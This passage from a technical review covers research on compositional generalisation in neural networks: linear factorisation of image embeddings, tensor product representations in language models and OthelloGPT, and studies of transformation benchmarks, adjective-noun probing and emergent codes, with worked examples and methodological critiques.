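$$z_{\text{blue, square}} = u_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{square}}$$

and likewise for every other combination. The vector for blue has to be the same whether the picture shows a circle or a square.

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, and a network places a red circle at (0, 0), a blue circle at (2, 0) and a red square at (0, 1). Changing red to blue adds (2, 0), and changing a circle to a square adds (0, 1), so a blue square should be at (2, 1). Suppose we then train linear readouts on only these three pictures. Ordinary training puts each boundary halfway between the classes, so the colour readout classifies a picture as blue when the first number is above 1, and the shape readout classifies it as a square when the second is above 0.5. Both readouts therefore classify a blue square at (2, 1)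 correctly.

If the network puts the blue square somewhere else at the same height, the shape readout still works, but the colour readout can fail:

| Position of the blue square | Colour readout trained on the other three | Can a straight boundary separate the colours of all four? | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | blue (correct) | yes | 1 |
| (0.8, 1) | red (wrong) | yes | 0.90 |
| (−1, 1) | red (wrong) | no | 0.61 |

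In the last row, the line between the two blue points passes between the two red ones, so no straight boundary can separate the colours. A curved boundary would work, such as a circle of radius 0.8 around (0, 0.5), which contains both red points and neither blue one. The embeddings still contain the colour, but a readout can learn this boundary only from data that includes the blue square. In the middle row, a straight boundary at 0.4 instead of 1 would separate the colours, but the three training pictures are again not enough to determine it.

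R² is the share of the variation in the embeddings that the best-fitting sum explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_x \lVert z(x) - (u_{\text{colour}(x)} + v_{\text{shape}(x)}) \rVert^2}{\sum_x \lVert z(x) - \bar z \rVert^2}$$

Here z̄ is the average embedding. As the middle row shows, a readout can fail on a new combination even when R² is 0.90.

### More images or more combinations

Uselis and colleagues used two concepts at a time, with n values each. The training data includes k combinations for each value, and the other n(n − k) combinations form the test. With n = 3 and k = 2, the design looks like this:

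| | Circle | Square | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | training | training | test |
| Blue | test | training | training |
| Green | training | test | training |

Within each combination, the pictures vary in other ways, such as position. The researchers trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, from scratch with one linear readout per concept. To give the networks the best possible chance, they kept the version from each run that did best on the test combinations, which makes the scores optimistic.

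Even so, the networks did badly with n = 3 and k = 2. On coloured handwritten digits, accuracy at naming the digit dropped by about 78% from nearly 100%, leaving it worse than guessing among three digits. The networks may have used colour as a shortcut to identify the digit. In training, each colour appears with only two of the three digits, and in the test it always appears with the third, so a network that relies on colour will rule out the correct answer. But in every dataset, accuracy on at least one concept fell by only 3% to 17%.

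Quadrupling the number of training images did not solve the problem, and accuracy on unseen combinations stayed 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones. However, this experiment used k = 1, so each colour always appeared with the same shape, and no number of such images could show whether a label refers to the colour or the shape. A repeat with photographs of real objects is a fairer test because it used k = 2, and more images did not help there either.

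Training on more combinations greatly improved accuracy on unseen ones. With ten digits and ten colours, the ResNet-50 scored 66.0% on unseen combinations when training covered 40 of the 100 combinations and 95.1% when it covered 80. Both training sets had 60,000 images, so the one with 80 combinations had half as many images of each. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, improved similarly, from 71.0% to 94.5%.

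One likely reason is that variety makes the shortcut less useful. If each colour appears with eight of the ten digits instead of four, knowing the colour rules out only two digits instead of six, so the network has to rely on shape. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy also rose when n increased and k stayed the same. That change made colour a better clue to the digit and meant the training data covered a smaller share of the grid, although it contained more combinations in total.

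Large collections of web images fall far short of this variety. In LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images, most pairings of common adjectives and nouns are missing or very rare, including "tiny seat" and "melted apple".

### Three phases of learning

To find out what had changed inside the networks, Uselis and colleagues measured their embeddings on a balanced set of pictures that included every combination. They describe three phases, with approximate boundaries:

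| Share of combinations in training | Linear readout trained on all combinations | Structure of the embeddings | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 10% | below 80% | entangled | about chance |
| 25% to 75% | about 100% | sums begin to appear | 60% to 80% |
| above 75% | about 100% | R² above 0.8 | above 90% on most datasets |

The middle phase resembles the blue square at (0.8, 1). A linear readout trained on every combination can find both concepts, but one trained on only some combinations gets many of the others wrong.

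In the last phase, the vectors for different concepts were also nearly at right angles, with an average cosine below 0.1 or 0.2. The printed formula averages positive and negative cosines, which can cancel, so this figure alone is weak evidence of right angles. The researchers' later study uses absolute values.

The researchers controlled which combinations each network saw, so the experiment is good evidence that variety causes both the linear structure and the better generalisation. It is weaker evidence that the linear structure causes the generalisation, because the two rose together and the researchers did not change one while holding the other fixed.

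### Why two combinations per value can be enough

If embeddings factorise exactly, a readout needs far fewer combinations. Uselis and colleagues prove that two per value are enough to classify all the others. In the grid above, no training picture shows a red triangle, but its embedding follows from three that do appear:

$$z_{\text{red, triangle}} = z_{\text{red, square}} - z_{\text{blue, square}} + z_{\text{blue, triangle}}$$

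When each combination is written as a colour vector plus a shape vector, the two square vectors cancel and so do the two blue ones, leaving red plus triangle. Each value appears in two training combinations, so the training pictures form a chain that links every colour to every shape, and any missing combination can be derived by the same kind of cancellation. With ten values per concept, 20 of the 100 combinations are enough to derive the rest.

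The proof also requires the vectors to be sufficiently independent, meaning that the 2n vectors together span 2n − 1 dimensions. If the vector for "triangle" could be built from the vectors for colours, for instance, a readout might fail to separate shape from colour.

The printed proof mistakenly treats the 2n training combinations as 2n independent equations for the 2n unknown vectors. Only 2n − 1 are independent, because adding the same vector to every colour vector and subtracting it from every shape vector leaves all the sums unchanged. The error does not affect the conclusion, since the readouts depend only on the sums.

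The theorem applies to a readout added to a trained network, so it does not show that a network trained on two combinations per value will develop embeddings of this form. In the experiments, strong linear structure appeared only when the training data covered most of the grid.

### How well pretrained networks do

Uselis and colleagues then tested networks that others had trained on large image collections. CLIP learns to match images with their captions, and DINO learns from images without captions or labels. The researchers left these networks unchanged, estimated a vector for each concept value from two combinations and used the vectors to classify the remaining combinations.

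No network was perfect, but on every dataset the best one exceeded 90% on at least some concepts. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2 did best on shape, size and orientation. The embeddings therefore partly have the right form, to a degree that depends on the concept.

In a second test, the researchers trained ordinary readouts on a growing share of the combinations. These are the accuracies for abstract shapes with 14 values per concept, with a linear readout first and a small nonlinear network second:

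| Pretrained network | 25% of combinations | 50% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 59% / 55% | 67% / 65% | 79% / 82% |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 60% / 67% | 71% / 80% | 80% / 92% |
| DINO, large vision transformer | 68% / 70% | 78% / 83% | 86% / 95% |
| CLIP, large vision transformer | 61% / 64% | 70% / 74% | 76% / 84% |

Pretraining helped, but the readouts still needed to be trained on varied combinations. As in the language tests, similar combinations may have appeared in the pretraining data, so the successes are weaker evidence that the networks can combine concepts in new ways, and the remaining errors are stronger evidence that they can't. Nonlinear readouts usually did better than linear ones, so a linear readout can't extract some of the information that transfers to new combinations.

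### What successful generalisation requires

The first study found that networks with linear structure generalise well. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) instead asked what embeddings must look like if generalisation succeeds. They assume a fixed embedding network and linear readouts trained on some of the combinations. This is also how people use CLIP. To find cats, they embed the caption "a photo of a cat" and use the resulting vector as the readout's weights.

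The researchers set three requirements:

- Divisibility: for every combination, such as "blue and square", there is a region of the embedding space where the readouts give exactly that answer.
- Transferability: readouts trained on any permitted set of combinations classify all combinations correctly.
- Stability: readouts trained on different permitted sets assign the same probabilities to every input.

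Transferability implies divisibility, because a model could never give the right answer for a combination that has no region. The researchers list divisibility separately because it determines how many dimensions the embeddings need.

Their main theorem covers m concepts with two values each, such as red or blue and circle or square. Training uses gradient descent with the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. The permitted sets can be either all those with 2^(m−1) + 1 combinations, just over half of the total, or all those with one combination and the m others that differ from it in a single concept. For ten concepts, each set contains 513 of the 1,024 combinations in the first case and 11 in the second. If all three requirements hold, the embeddings must factorise linearly, and the difference between the two vectors for one concept must be at right angles to the difference for any other.

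The proof relies on a known result about training. When a straight boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin. This boundary lies halfway along the shortest line between the two classes and at right angles to it, where each class includes all the points between its members. With colour and shape, the argument goes as follows:

1. Train on a red circle, a blue circle and a red square. The blue circle is the only blue picture, so it lies exactly on the edge of the margin.
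2. Other permitted sets make each of the other pictures the only one of its colour. Stability means that the boundary is the same every time, so all four pictures lie exactly on the edge. The colour score is therefore the same for both blue pictures and the same for both red ones. By the same argument, the shape score does not depend on colour.
3. The shortest line from the blue circle to the red pictures ends at the red circle or somewhere between it and the red square. Moving along it can only make the shape score more square-like. The shortest line from the red circle to the blue pictures has the same length and the opposite direction, but moving along it can also only make the score more square-like. Both can be true only if the shape score does not change, so the first line ends exactly at the red circle.
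4. The step from red circle to blue circle is therefore fixed by the colour readout alone. The same holds for squares, so changing red to blue always adds the same vector, and the embeddings are sums.
5. Changing the shape does not alter the colour score, so the shape step is at right angles to the weights of the colour readout, which point along the colour step.

Even when each embedding is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, a trained readout can fail on an unseen combination. Suppose the red circle is at (0, 0), the blue circle at (2, 0), the red square at (1.5, 1) and the blue square at (3.5, 1). These embeddings factorise exactly, but the steps for colour and shape are not at right angles. A colour readout trained on the two circles and the blue square puts its boundary where the first coordinate is 1, so it labels the red square blue. The method from the first study would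 find a better readout by solving for the separate vectors, but ordinary training on these three pictures does not.

Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse for two-valued concepts. If the embeddings are sums and the differences are at right angles, readouts trained on any permitted set classify every combination correctly. Every such set contains a pair of pictures that differ only in the concept being classified. By Pythagoras's theorem, the embeddings of that pair are as close as any two points from opposite classes can be, so training always finds the same boundary.

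### How many dimensions the embeddings need

The number of dimensions must be at least the number of concepts, however many values each concept has. For example, three two-valued concepts produce eight combinations, and each readout divides the embedding space along a straight boundary. On a flat surface, three lines create at most seven regions, so at least one combination has nowhere to go. In d dimensions, m boundaries create at most

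$$\sum_{r=0}^{d} \binom{m}{r}$$

regions, which is less than 2^m whenever d is smaller than m.

One dimension per concept is enough even if a concept has many values. Sizes 1 to 4 could be four points along a line, with the readout for size j giving the score 2jc − j² at position c. For a picture of size 3, the four scores are 5, 8, 9 and 8, so the correct size has the highest score.

The number of dimensions needed in practice also depends on the training loss. When the researchers optimised embeddings directly, a loss that compares a concept's values with one another needed close to the minimum number of dimensions. A loss that treats each value as a separate yes-or-no question needed about twice as many.

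The bound applies when every combination of values has to be possible, so it does not conflict with superposition, where only a few of the many features are active at once.

### Measurements on CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

Uselis and colleagues measured how closely embeddings match this form in CLIP, SigLIP (a family similar to CLIP, trained to judge whether an image and a caption match) and DINO. One dataset combines six concepts into 180,000 pictures of simple shapes. If its embeddings factorised exactly, 49 vectors, one for each concept value, would be enough to reproduce them all.

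The researchers first discarded any part of the embeddings that the readouts did not use, then rescaled the rest so that it varied equally in every direction. Without rescaling, a single dominant concept can inflate R². In one of their invented examples, the embeddings contain no information about the second concept, yet R² is 0.991 before rescaling and 0.564 after.

The pretrained networks had modest R² values of 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for an untrained network. A score in this range does not mean that the embeddings are close to sums. In the earlier example with the blue square at (−1, 1), R² after the same rescaling is 0.55, yet the colour readout fails completely. That example has only two dimensions, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. The unexplained part of the networks' embeddings was spread over many directions, so one missing component does not account for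 it.

The evidence that vectors for different concepts are at right angles is stronger. Their absolute cosine averaged 0.09 to 0.12, an angle of about 84 degrees, while vectors for values of the same concept averaged 0.53 to 0.55. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, with an absolute cosine of about 0.03. But the untrained network averaged 0.32 between concepts, so training moved the vectors closer to right angles.

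Networks with a higher R² also tended to be more accurate on unseen combinations. This held on all three main datasets and for training sets of very different sizes, although the trend flattened where most networks were nearly perfect. It also held with CLIP-style captions as readouts, including on pictures of unusual adjective-noun pairings. The correlation could arise because better networks score higher on both measures, so it does not show that raising R² would improve generalisation. The first study is better evidence on causes because the researchers chose each network's training data.

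### How far the theorem reaches

Stability requires identical probabilities after every retraining, though most users would be satisfied with correct answers. Suppose the blue square in the first example is at (2.2, 1) instead of (2, 1). The embeddings are then not exact sums, but readouts trained on any three of the four pictures still classify the fourth correctly. The boundaries move only slightly. For example, the colour boundary is at 1 when the blue square is missing from training and at 1.1 when the blue circle is missing. A model can therefore classify unseen combinations correctly without exact linear factorisation.

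Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation and suggest studying approximate versions. They also give examples in which linear readouts classify every combination perfectly even though R² is as low as 0.32. In some of these examples, the points lie so close to the decision boundaries that a small disturbance would change their classification. A version of the theorem that allowed small changes in probability might show how far embeddings can depart from sums before generalisation becomes unreliable.

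The restriction to linear readouts also matters. In the first study, a small nonlinear readout on DINO's embeddings reached 95%, while a linear one reached 86%. The researchers respond that the nonlinear readout's last layer is linear, so its hidden layers can be counted as part of the network that produces the embeddings. The theorem then describes the last hidden layer rather than DINO's own embeddings. But the theorem also assumes that the embeddings stay fixed while the readouts are retrained, and these hidden layers would change with each training set.

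The theorem covers which concepts are present, but not how they relate. The researchers illustrate their question with pictures of a cat on a person and a person on a cat. A network meets their requirements if it recognises the cat and the person in both pictures. It does not have to represent which one is on top, and a simple sum of the two concepts could not represent this.

### New combinations of transformations

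Many visual tasks combine steps that happen one after another, unlike colour and shape, which are present in a picture at the same time. *COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for combining such steps. A network receives a grid of coloured objects and a list of transformations, and has to produce the resulting grid. The 28 transformations include moving an object up by one cell, rotating it, cropping it and duplicating it. Their order can matter, since cropping an object's right side and then duplicating it gives two cropped copies, while duplicating it first leaves one copy whole.

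They trained four kinds of transformer from scratch, with about a million parameters each and 100,000 examples per experiment. The grid transformer has extra information about positions and objects, the looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, and LLaDA is a language-model design that fills in masked symbols. The table gives the percentage of grids that were correct in every cell, first on familiar kinds of problem and then on new ones:

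| Training → new problems | Ordinary transformer | Grid transformer | Looped transformer | LLaDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps and pairs → new pairs | 16.5 / 0.0 | 59.8 / 0.0 | 81.0 / 0.1 | 44.9 / 0.0 |
| Pairs only → new pairs | 17.8 / 0.0 | 68.5 / 0.0 | 79.0 / 0.1 | 46.2 / 0.0 |
| Single steps and pairs → three steps | 29.4 / 4.0 | 63.3 / 8.3 | 82.0 / 7.2 | 84.1 / 7.8 |
| One or two objects → three or four | 98.4 / 78.9 | 99.3 / 90.1 | 93.8 / 85.5 | 99.5 / 90.1 |

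The networks handled additional objects fairly well but almost never handled new pairs of transformations, even after training on each transformation separately. Strict scoring cannot explain these failures, because the looped transformer got about 80% of familiar problems completely right under the same rule. One common mistake was to apply a transformation from training instead of the requested one, such as moving an object right instead of up.

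More training examples and longer training did not help, much as more images of the same combinations had not helped Uselis and colleagues' networks. Their results suggest that training on more transformation sequences that differ from each other might help instead. This might not work as well here, because a network has to apply the second transformation to the result of the first, which is harder than recognising two properties of one object.

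Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues also gave similar problems to large language models, with five worked examples in each prompt and the grids as text. When the examples included the required pair of transformations, a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 of 50 problems and OpenAI's o3 solved 19. When the pair was new, Gemini solved 14 and o3 solved 4. Newer models have since replaced both, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Gemini's score with familiar pairs fell from 39 to 28 when codes such as "t1" replaced the names of the transformations, which suggests that pretraining helped the language models.

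## Language tasks: whether representations and behaviour agree

Uselis and colleagues found that image models whose embeddings are closer to sums tend to do better on new combinations. Sums of word vectors cannot represent sentences in the same way, because "John saw Mary" and "Mary saw John" have the same sum. Several studies from 2026 look for a structure in trained networks that distinguishes such sentences, or test whether networks with more structure also behave more compositionally.

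### Binding words to roles

Paul Smolensky's tensor product representations (TPRs) solve the problem by pairing each filler, here a word, with its role in the sentence. Every filler and every role has its own vector. To bind a filler to a role, you multiply each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector, which gives a grid of numbers. The sum of these grids represents the sentence:

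$$T = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

Here f_i is a filler, r_i is its role and ⊗ is the multiplication just described. Let the role vectors be (1, 1) for the one who sees and (1, −1) for the one who is seen, and leave out the verb, which is the same in both sentences. "John saw Mary" then becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

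and "Mary saw John" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first column is the plain sum (4, 3) in both sentences. The second column has opposite signs in the two sentences, so it distinguishes who saw whom. Adding the two columns and halving the result gives the vector for the one who sees, which is (1, 2) for John in the first sentence and (3, 1) for Mary in the second. This step is called unbinding, and it is exact whenever no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

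A TPR builds "John-as-seer" and "John-as-seen" from the same vector for John, so they are not the separate atoms that Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to. A system that has this vector and the two role vectors can represent John in either role.

### Fitting tensor products to trained networks

McCoy and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks develop TPRs without being designed to. They guessed which roles a network might use, then learned filler and role vectors that reproduce its activations as closely as possible. Because a network may store the same structure in rotated or stretched form, they also learned a linear transformation from the grid to the activations. They then replaced the network's activations with these approximations and checked whether the rest of the network still gave the right answer.

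They started with small networks that copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. When roles gave each letter's position from both ends of the list, the networks still answered almost always correctly, averaging at least 97.3% in each of the 12 combinations of task and architecture. When all letters shared one role, which amounts to a plain sum, the networks failed, but the plain sum worked fairly well on a sorting task, where the order of the input is irrelevant. Roles based on a letter's neighbours did worse than roles based on position, even though there were 729 neighbour roles and only 21 position roles, so a good fit isn't simply a result of having more numbers to adjust.

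McCoy and colleagues studied the vector that each of seven language models produces for the full stop after a sentence. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from this vector, then gave it the TPR version instead. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder made no errors with either. For more complex sentences, it was more accurate with the TPR version than with the model's own vector. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, accuracy was 96% with the TPR version and 71% with the model's own vectors.

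McCoy and colleagues infer that the model contains a noisy version of the TPR and that the formula removes the noise. But the formula receives the actual words and their positions as input, so it can restore information that the model's vector has lost. The result is good evidence that the decoder relies on this structure, but the model has preserved less of the sentence than the result suggests.

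Experiments on GPT-OSS itself do not use the separate decoder. The six tasks included arithmetic, logic, predicting the output of code and turning active sentences into passive ones. When the researchers replaced the vectors for the variable part of each prompt at every layer, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original. The best-fitting roles depended on the task, and each token's vector also had to include the words before it.

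They also edited single parts of the representation. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" as the object's adjective and added it as the subject's adjective. The model then usually answered as if the sentence had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%. Changing only the affected word's vector was usually enough to replace that word, but worked much less well for moving it to another role, so the information about structure is spread over several tokens.

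### Whether the roles and fillers are really separate

A good fit can be misleading, because a flexible enough formula can store a separate vector for every pair of filler and role. McCoy and colleagues therefore left some pairs out when they fitted the formula. For example, no list in the fitting data had C in third place. If the network represents each pair as unrelated to the others, the formula has no basis for predicting the missing ones. It could still place the familiar letters correctly and the others at random, which would succeed one time in six with three missing pairs.

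The formula did clearly better than this in almost every network, with exceptions such as GPT-OSS on arithmetic. This result is the strongest evidence that the networks combine fillers and roles systematically. However, it does not test whether the networks generalise compositionally, because the researchers withheld the pairs only from the formula, and the networks had trained on lists with C in third place.

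In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) fitted the same kind of formula to sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". The formula explained over 90% of the variation in the vectors of three embedding models, and over 60% in three language models' vectors for the full stop. The second figure may be lower because the language models weren't trained to make the full stop's vector represent a sentence.

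They also showed that a TPR predicts the vector arithmetic that Net2Vec had tried with image concepts. In small networks that process lists of numbers, the vector for "2 1 7" minus "3 1 0" plus "3 5 0" should give "2 5 7", because only the change from 1 to 5 in second place remains. The correct list ranked first 99.2% of the time, even though the three inputs were allowed as answers. But a sum of separate atoms, such as "5-in-second-place", predicts the same result. Successful arithmetic therefore shows that changes add up, but the test with missing pairs is needed to show that positions share the same parts.

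The same difficulty arises in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026), which studies OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Earlier work found that linear probes can recover the state of the board from the model's activations. The probes use 192 separate directions, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares (empty, holding a piece of the player to move, or holding an opponent's piece).

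Lee and colleagues instead learned one vector for each square and one for each of the three states, which they call colours. Their probe turns the activations into a grid B and scores each square s and colour c as

$$\text{score}(s,c) = r_s^{\top} B\, f_c$$

With 52 numbers per square and two per colour, the TPR probe matched the linear probes' 99% accuracy using only 57.5% as many parameters. To test whether any compression would work as well, the researchers shrank the linear probes to the same size with truncated singular value decomposition, a standard method, and accuracy fell to 85%. This comparison somewhat favours the TPR probe, because the researchers trained it at its final size but shrank the linear probes after training.

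With 64 numbers per square, the TPR probe is equivalent to the linear ones, so most of the evidence comes from what the smaller version learned. Its training didn't specify which squares are neighbours, yet about 60% of the squares with the most similar vectors were neighbours on the board. The row and column distances between squares explained 54% of the variation in similarity between their vectors. This figure was 24% when the researchers replaced OthelloGPT's activations with sums of random vectors for the same board positions, and 3% with random boards. Some of the geometry therefore comes from the game's typical positions, but more than half seems to come from the model.

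Changing a square's colour in the grid also changed the model's predicted moves to match almost perfectly, but edits with the linear probes worked just as well, so this result does not favour TPRs. Lee and colleagues do not claim that OthelloGPT computes tensor products or has separate parts for squares and colours.

### Homomorphism error

If compositional structure helps networks generalise, networks with more of it should do better on new combinations. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, tested this with small transformers trained on commands like those in SCAN. A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves an operation. The logarithm is one, since log(xy) = log x + log y: you can combine two numbers before or after taking logarithms, as long as you switch from multiplication to addition. Similarly,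 the network's state for "jump twice" should follow from its states for "jump" and "twice" by some fixed rule. Homomorphism error measures how far it departs from such a rule:

$$\text{HE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \Phi(e_1 \circ e_2) - \Phi(e_1) \star \Phi(e_2) \rVert^2\big]$$

Here Φ gives the network's state at one layer, e₁ ∘ e₂ is the combined expression, and ⋆ is an operation learned from examples. An and Du averaged the error over three types of operation, from a linear one to a small neural network. They measured this error separately for modifiers, such as "twice", and for commands joined by a connector, such as "look then walk".

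They trained networks on short commands with up to 15 meaningless words inserted, then tested them on longer commands without such words. As the number of inserted words rose from 0 to 15, average accuracy fell from about 47% to 42%, while the error for modifiers rose from about 0.002 to 0.012. A curve fitted to the averages for each noise level explained 73% of the variation in accuracy. However, the inserted words could have raised the error and lowered accuracy independently, so the correlation doesn't show that either affected the other. Changing the number of layers from one to ten had little effect on accuracy or the error.

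An and Du then added the error for modifiers to the training loss as a penalty. The penalty reduced the measured error and improved accuracy on the longer commands by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.023). Because they changed the training directly, the result is better evidence of cause and effect than the correlation. It shows that the penalty helped, but not that it helped by making the network more compositional.

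The definition of the combined state makes that explanation doubtful. For "jump twice", An and Du use the average of the states for "jump" and "twice". If those states are (2, 0) and (0, 4), the target is (1, 2), and an operation that averages its two inputs predicts it perfectly. This holds for any two states, in a compositional network or a random one. The remaining error may therefore reflect the size of the activations or how well the operation was fitted. A state that the network computes for the whole phrase would be a more informative target, and a penalty of the same strength unrelated to composition would be a useful control.

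### What models represent and what they answer

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared representations and answers in the same models. They used four families (LLaMA-2, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2), each with a base model, a version trained to follow instructions and a larger version. There were three tasks:

- AddOne asks whether a sentence still holds without its adjective. A runner who set a new record set a record, but an alleged thief may not be a thief.
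- PLANE asks whether an adjective carries over to a broader category. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal.
- CompComb has 45 sets of words such as "coat", "trenchcoat" and "turncoat", and asks which compound is closer in meaning to the noun.

For AddOne and PLANE, the researchers trained linear probes to predict the correct answer from every fifth layer. For CompComb, they checked whether the vector for "coat" was closer to "trenchcoat" than to "turncoat". The results were consistently above chance and similar in all versions of a model. The models' answers were much less stable, especially on AddOne:

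| Family | Base | Instruction-trained | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | 78.0 | 18.0 | 78.5 |
| CodeLlama | 78.5 | 75.4 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 77.6 | 20.9 | 12.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 78.5 | 29.6 | 59.8 |

On PLANE, the models' answers scored only 33 to 43 in every version. These are weighted F1 scores, which average the F1 for "yes" and "no" in proportion to how often each is the correct answer. On CompComb, accuracy ranged from 45% to 96%, and the larger versions of LLaMA-2 and Gemma 2 did worse than the base models.

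Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models reliably encode compositional information but often fail to use it. A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that some models give the same answer to every question. If half of the correct answers are "yes", a model that always says "yes" has an F1 of 2/3 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so its weighted score is 33.33. Five of the 12 models have exactly this score on PLANE. On AddOne, three models have exactly 78.49, which is what a constant answer would get if it were correct about 85% of the time. The opposite constant answer would score about 4. The collapse after instruction training may therefore come largely from a change in the model's default answer, and the base models' high scores may not show any understanding of adjectives.

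The probes also had the advantage of training on labelled examples of the task. A probe could learn, for instance, that "alleged" usually goes with "no", even if the model had never combined "alleged" with "thief". On questions where one answer is correct 85% of the time, always giving that answer is a stronger baseline than random guessing. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the models use the information the probes find. Changing that information inside a model and checking whether the answer changes, as McCoy and colleagues did, would test this directly.

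### Codes that networks invent

In another group of experiments, networks develop their own code. A sender network receives a meaning, such as "Ollie loves Osgood", and writes a short string of letters. A receiver network has to reconstruct the meaning from the string. Training rewards both networks for success, and the letters have no preset meaning. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020) reported virtually no correlation between how compositional such codes were and how well they worked for new meanings.

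The result depends on how one measures compositionality. A common measure, topographic similarity, is high when similar meanings have similar strings. Synonyms and free word order lower this score, even though human languages have both and are compositional. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) attributes the missing correlation to this flaw in the measure, citing a reanalysis by Conklin and Smith.

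Conklin and Smith (2023), in *Compositionality with Variation Reliably Emerges in Neural Networks*, measured four kinds of variation instead: synonyms, letters with several meanings, free word order and letters that mix several parts of the meaning. Each score runs from 0 for a perfectly regular code to 1 for a maximally variable one. The synonym score is the entropy of the letters used for a word, divided by the maximum possible entropy. If the sender writes "Ollie" as A half the time and as B otherwise, the entropy is 1 bit. With 26 letters the maximum is 4.7 bits, so the score is about 0.21.

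The meanings combined 25 subjects, 25 verbs and 25 objects. *Information Structure in Mappings*, which includes this study as a chapter, gives the following averages over 20 runs. The last column is for a test set chosen to contain combinations unlike those in training:

| Size of hidden layers | Average variation | Ordinary new meanings | Unfamiliar combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.50 | 97.5% | 72.9% |
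| 500 | 0.56 | 97.7% | 82.1% |
| 800 | 0.69 | 97.5% | 81.3% |

All the codes were more regular than a random code, which scores 0.99, but far from perfectly regular. Greater regularity did not guarantee better generalisation across network sizes. The smallest networks had the most regular codes but the lowest average accuracy on unfamiliar combinations, though their results varied widely.

At the smallest size, Conklin and Smith tracked the relationship between regularity and generalisation during training, using overlapping windows of 100 passes through the data. Early on, runs with more regular codes generalised considerably better, but this correlation later weakened towards statistical insignificance. They suggest that a code needs a certain amount of regularity, beyond which more makes little difference. Regularity and accuracy both increase during training, so some of the early correlation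 may reflect how far a run has progressed.

Conklin and Smith count a code as compositional if it generalises successfully. All their codes meet this definition, but using it means the study cannot provide independent evidence that compositional codes generalise. The correlation with regularity does not have this problem, because regularity is measured separately from accuracy.

### How the results fit together

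If training shapes only the combinations it contains, as McCoy and colleagues suggest, a network that has never seen "hedgehog" as an object may represent that combination differently from a TPR, even if its other representations fit a TPR well. That would explain how a network with systematic representations can still fail on COGS. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) found that more data and larger models can be enough for ordinary networks to generalise, provided that training covers the range of tasks well. Better coverage would leave fewer combinations that training had not shaped.

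A model can also fail after it has represented the relevant information. It may contain what it needs to judge "alleged thief" but have a strong tendency to answer "yes". Probes would then find the information even though the answers were poor. This is compatible with successful edits in GPT-OSS, because McCoy and colleagues chose tasks that the model already performed well.

A threshold would explain why regularity predicts generalisation early in training but not later. Once every run has enough structure, the remaining differences in accuracy must come from something else. A study of fully trained networks could then find no correlation between regularity and generalisation, even if none of the networks could generalise without the structure.

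The links between homomorphism error and accuracy under noise, and between regularity and accuracy in invented codes, are only correlations. Dhar and colleagues provide weaker evidence because they compare only averages for probes and answers. This does not show whether a model answers correctly on the same items that a probe gets right. The edits to GPT-OSS and OthelloGPT show that those models' outputs depend on the edited information, but only for familiar kinds of input.

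An experiment could connect representations and behaviour by withholding a combination from the network as well as from the TPR. Researchers could train a network without examples of "hedgehog" as an object, fit a TPR to its representations of other sentences, and use the TPR to predict the missing representation. If the network fails on "The baby liked the hedgehog" but succeeds when they insert the predicted vector, its later layers can handle the combination and the fault is in how it represents the sentence. If it still fails, either the prediction is wrong or the later layers have not learned to use such a vector.
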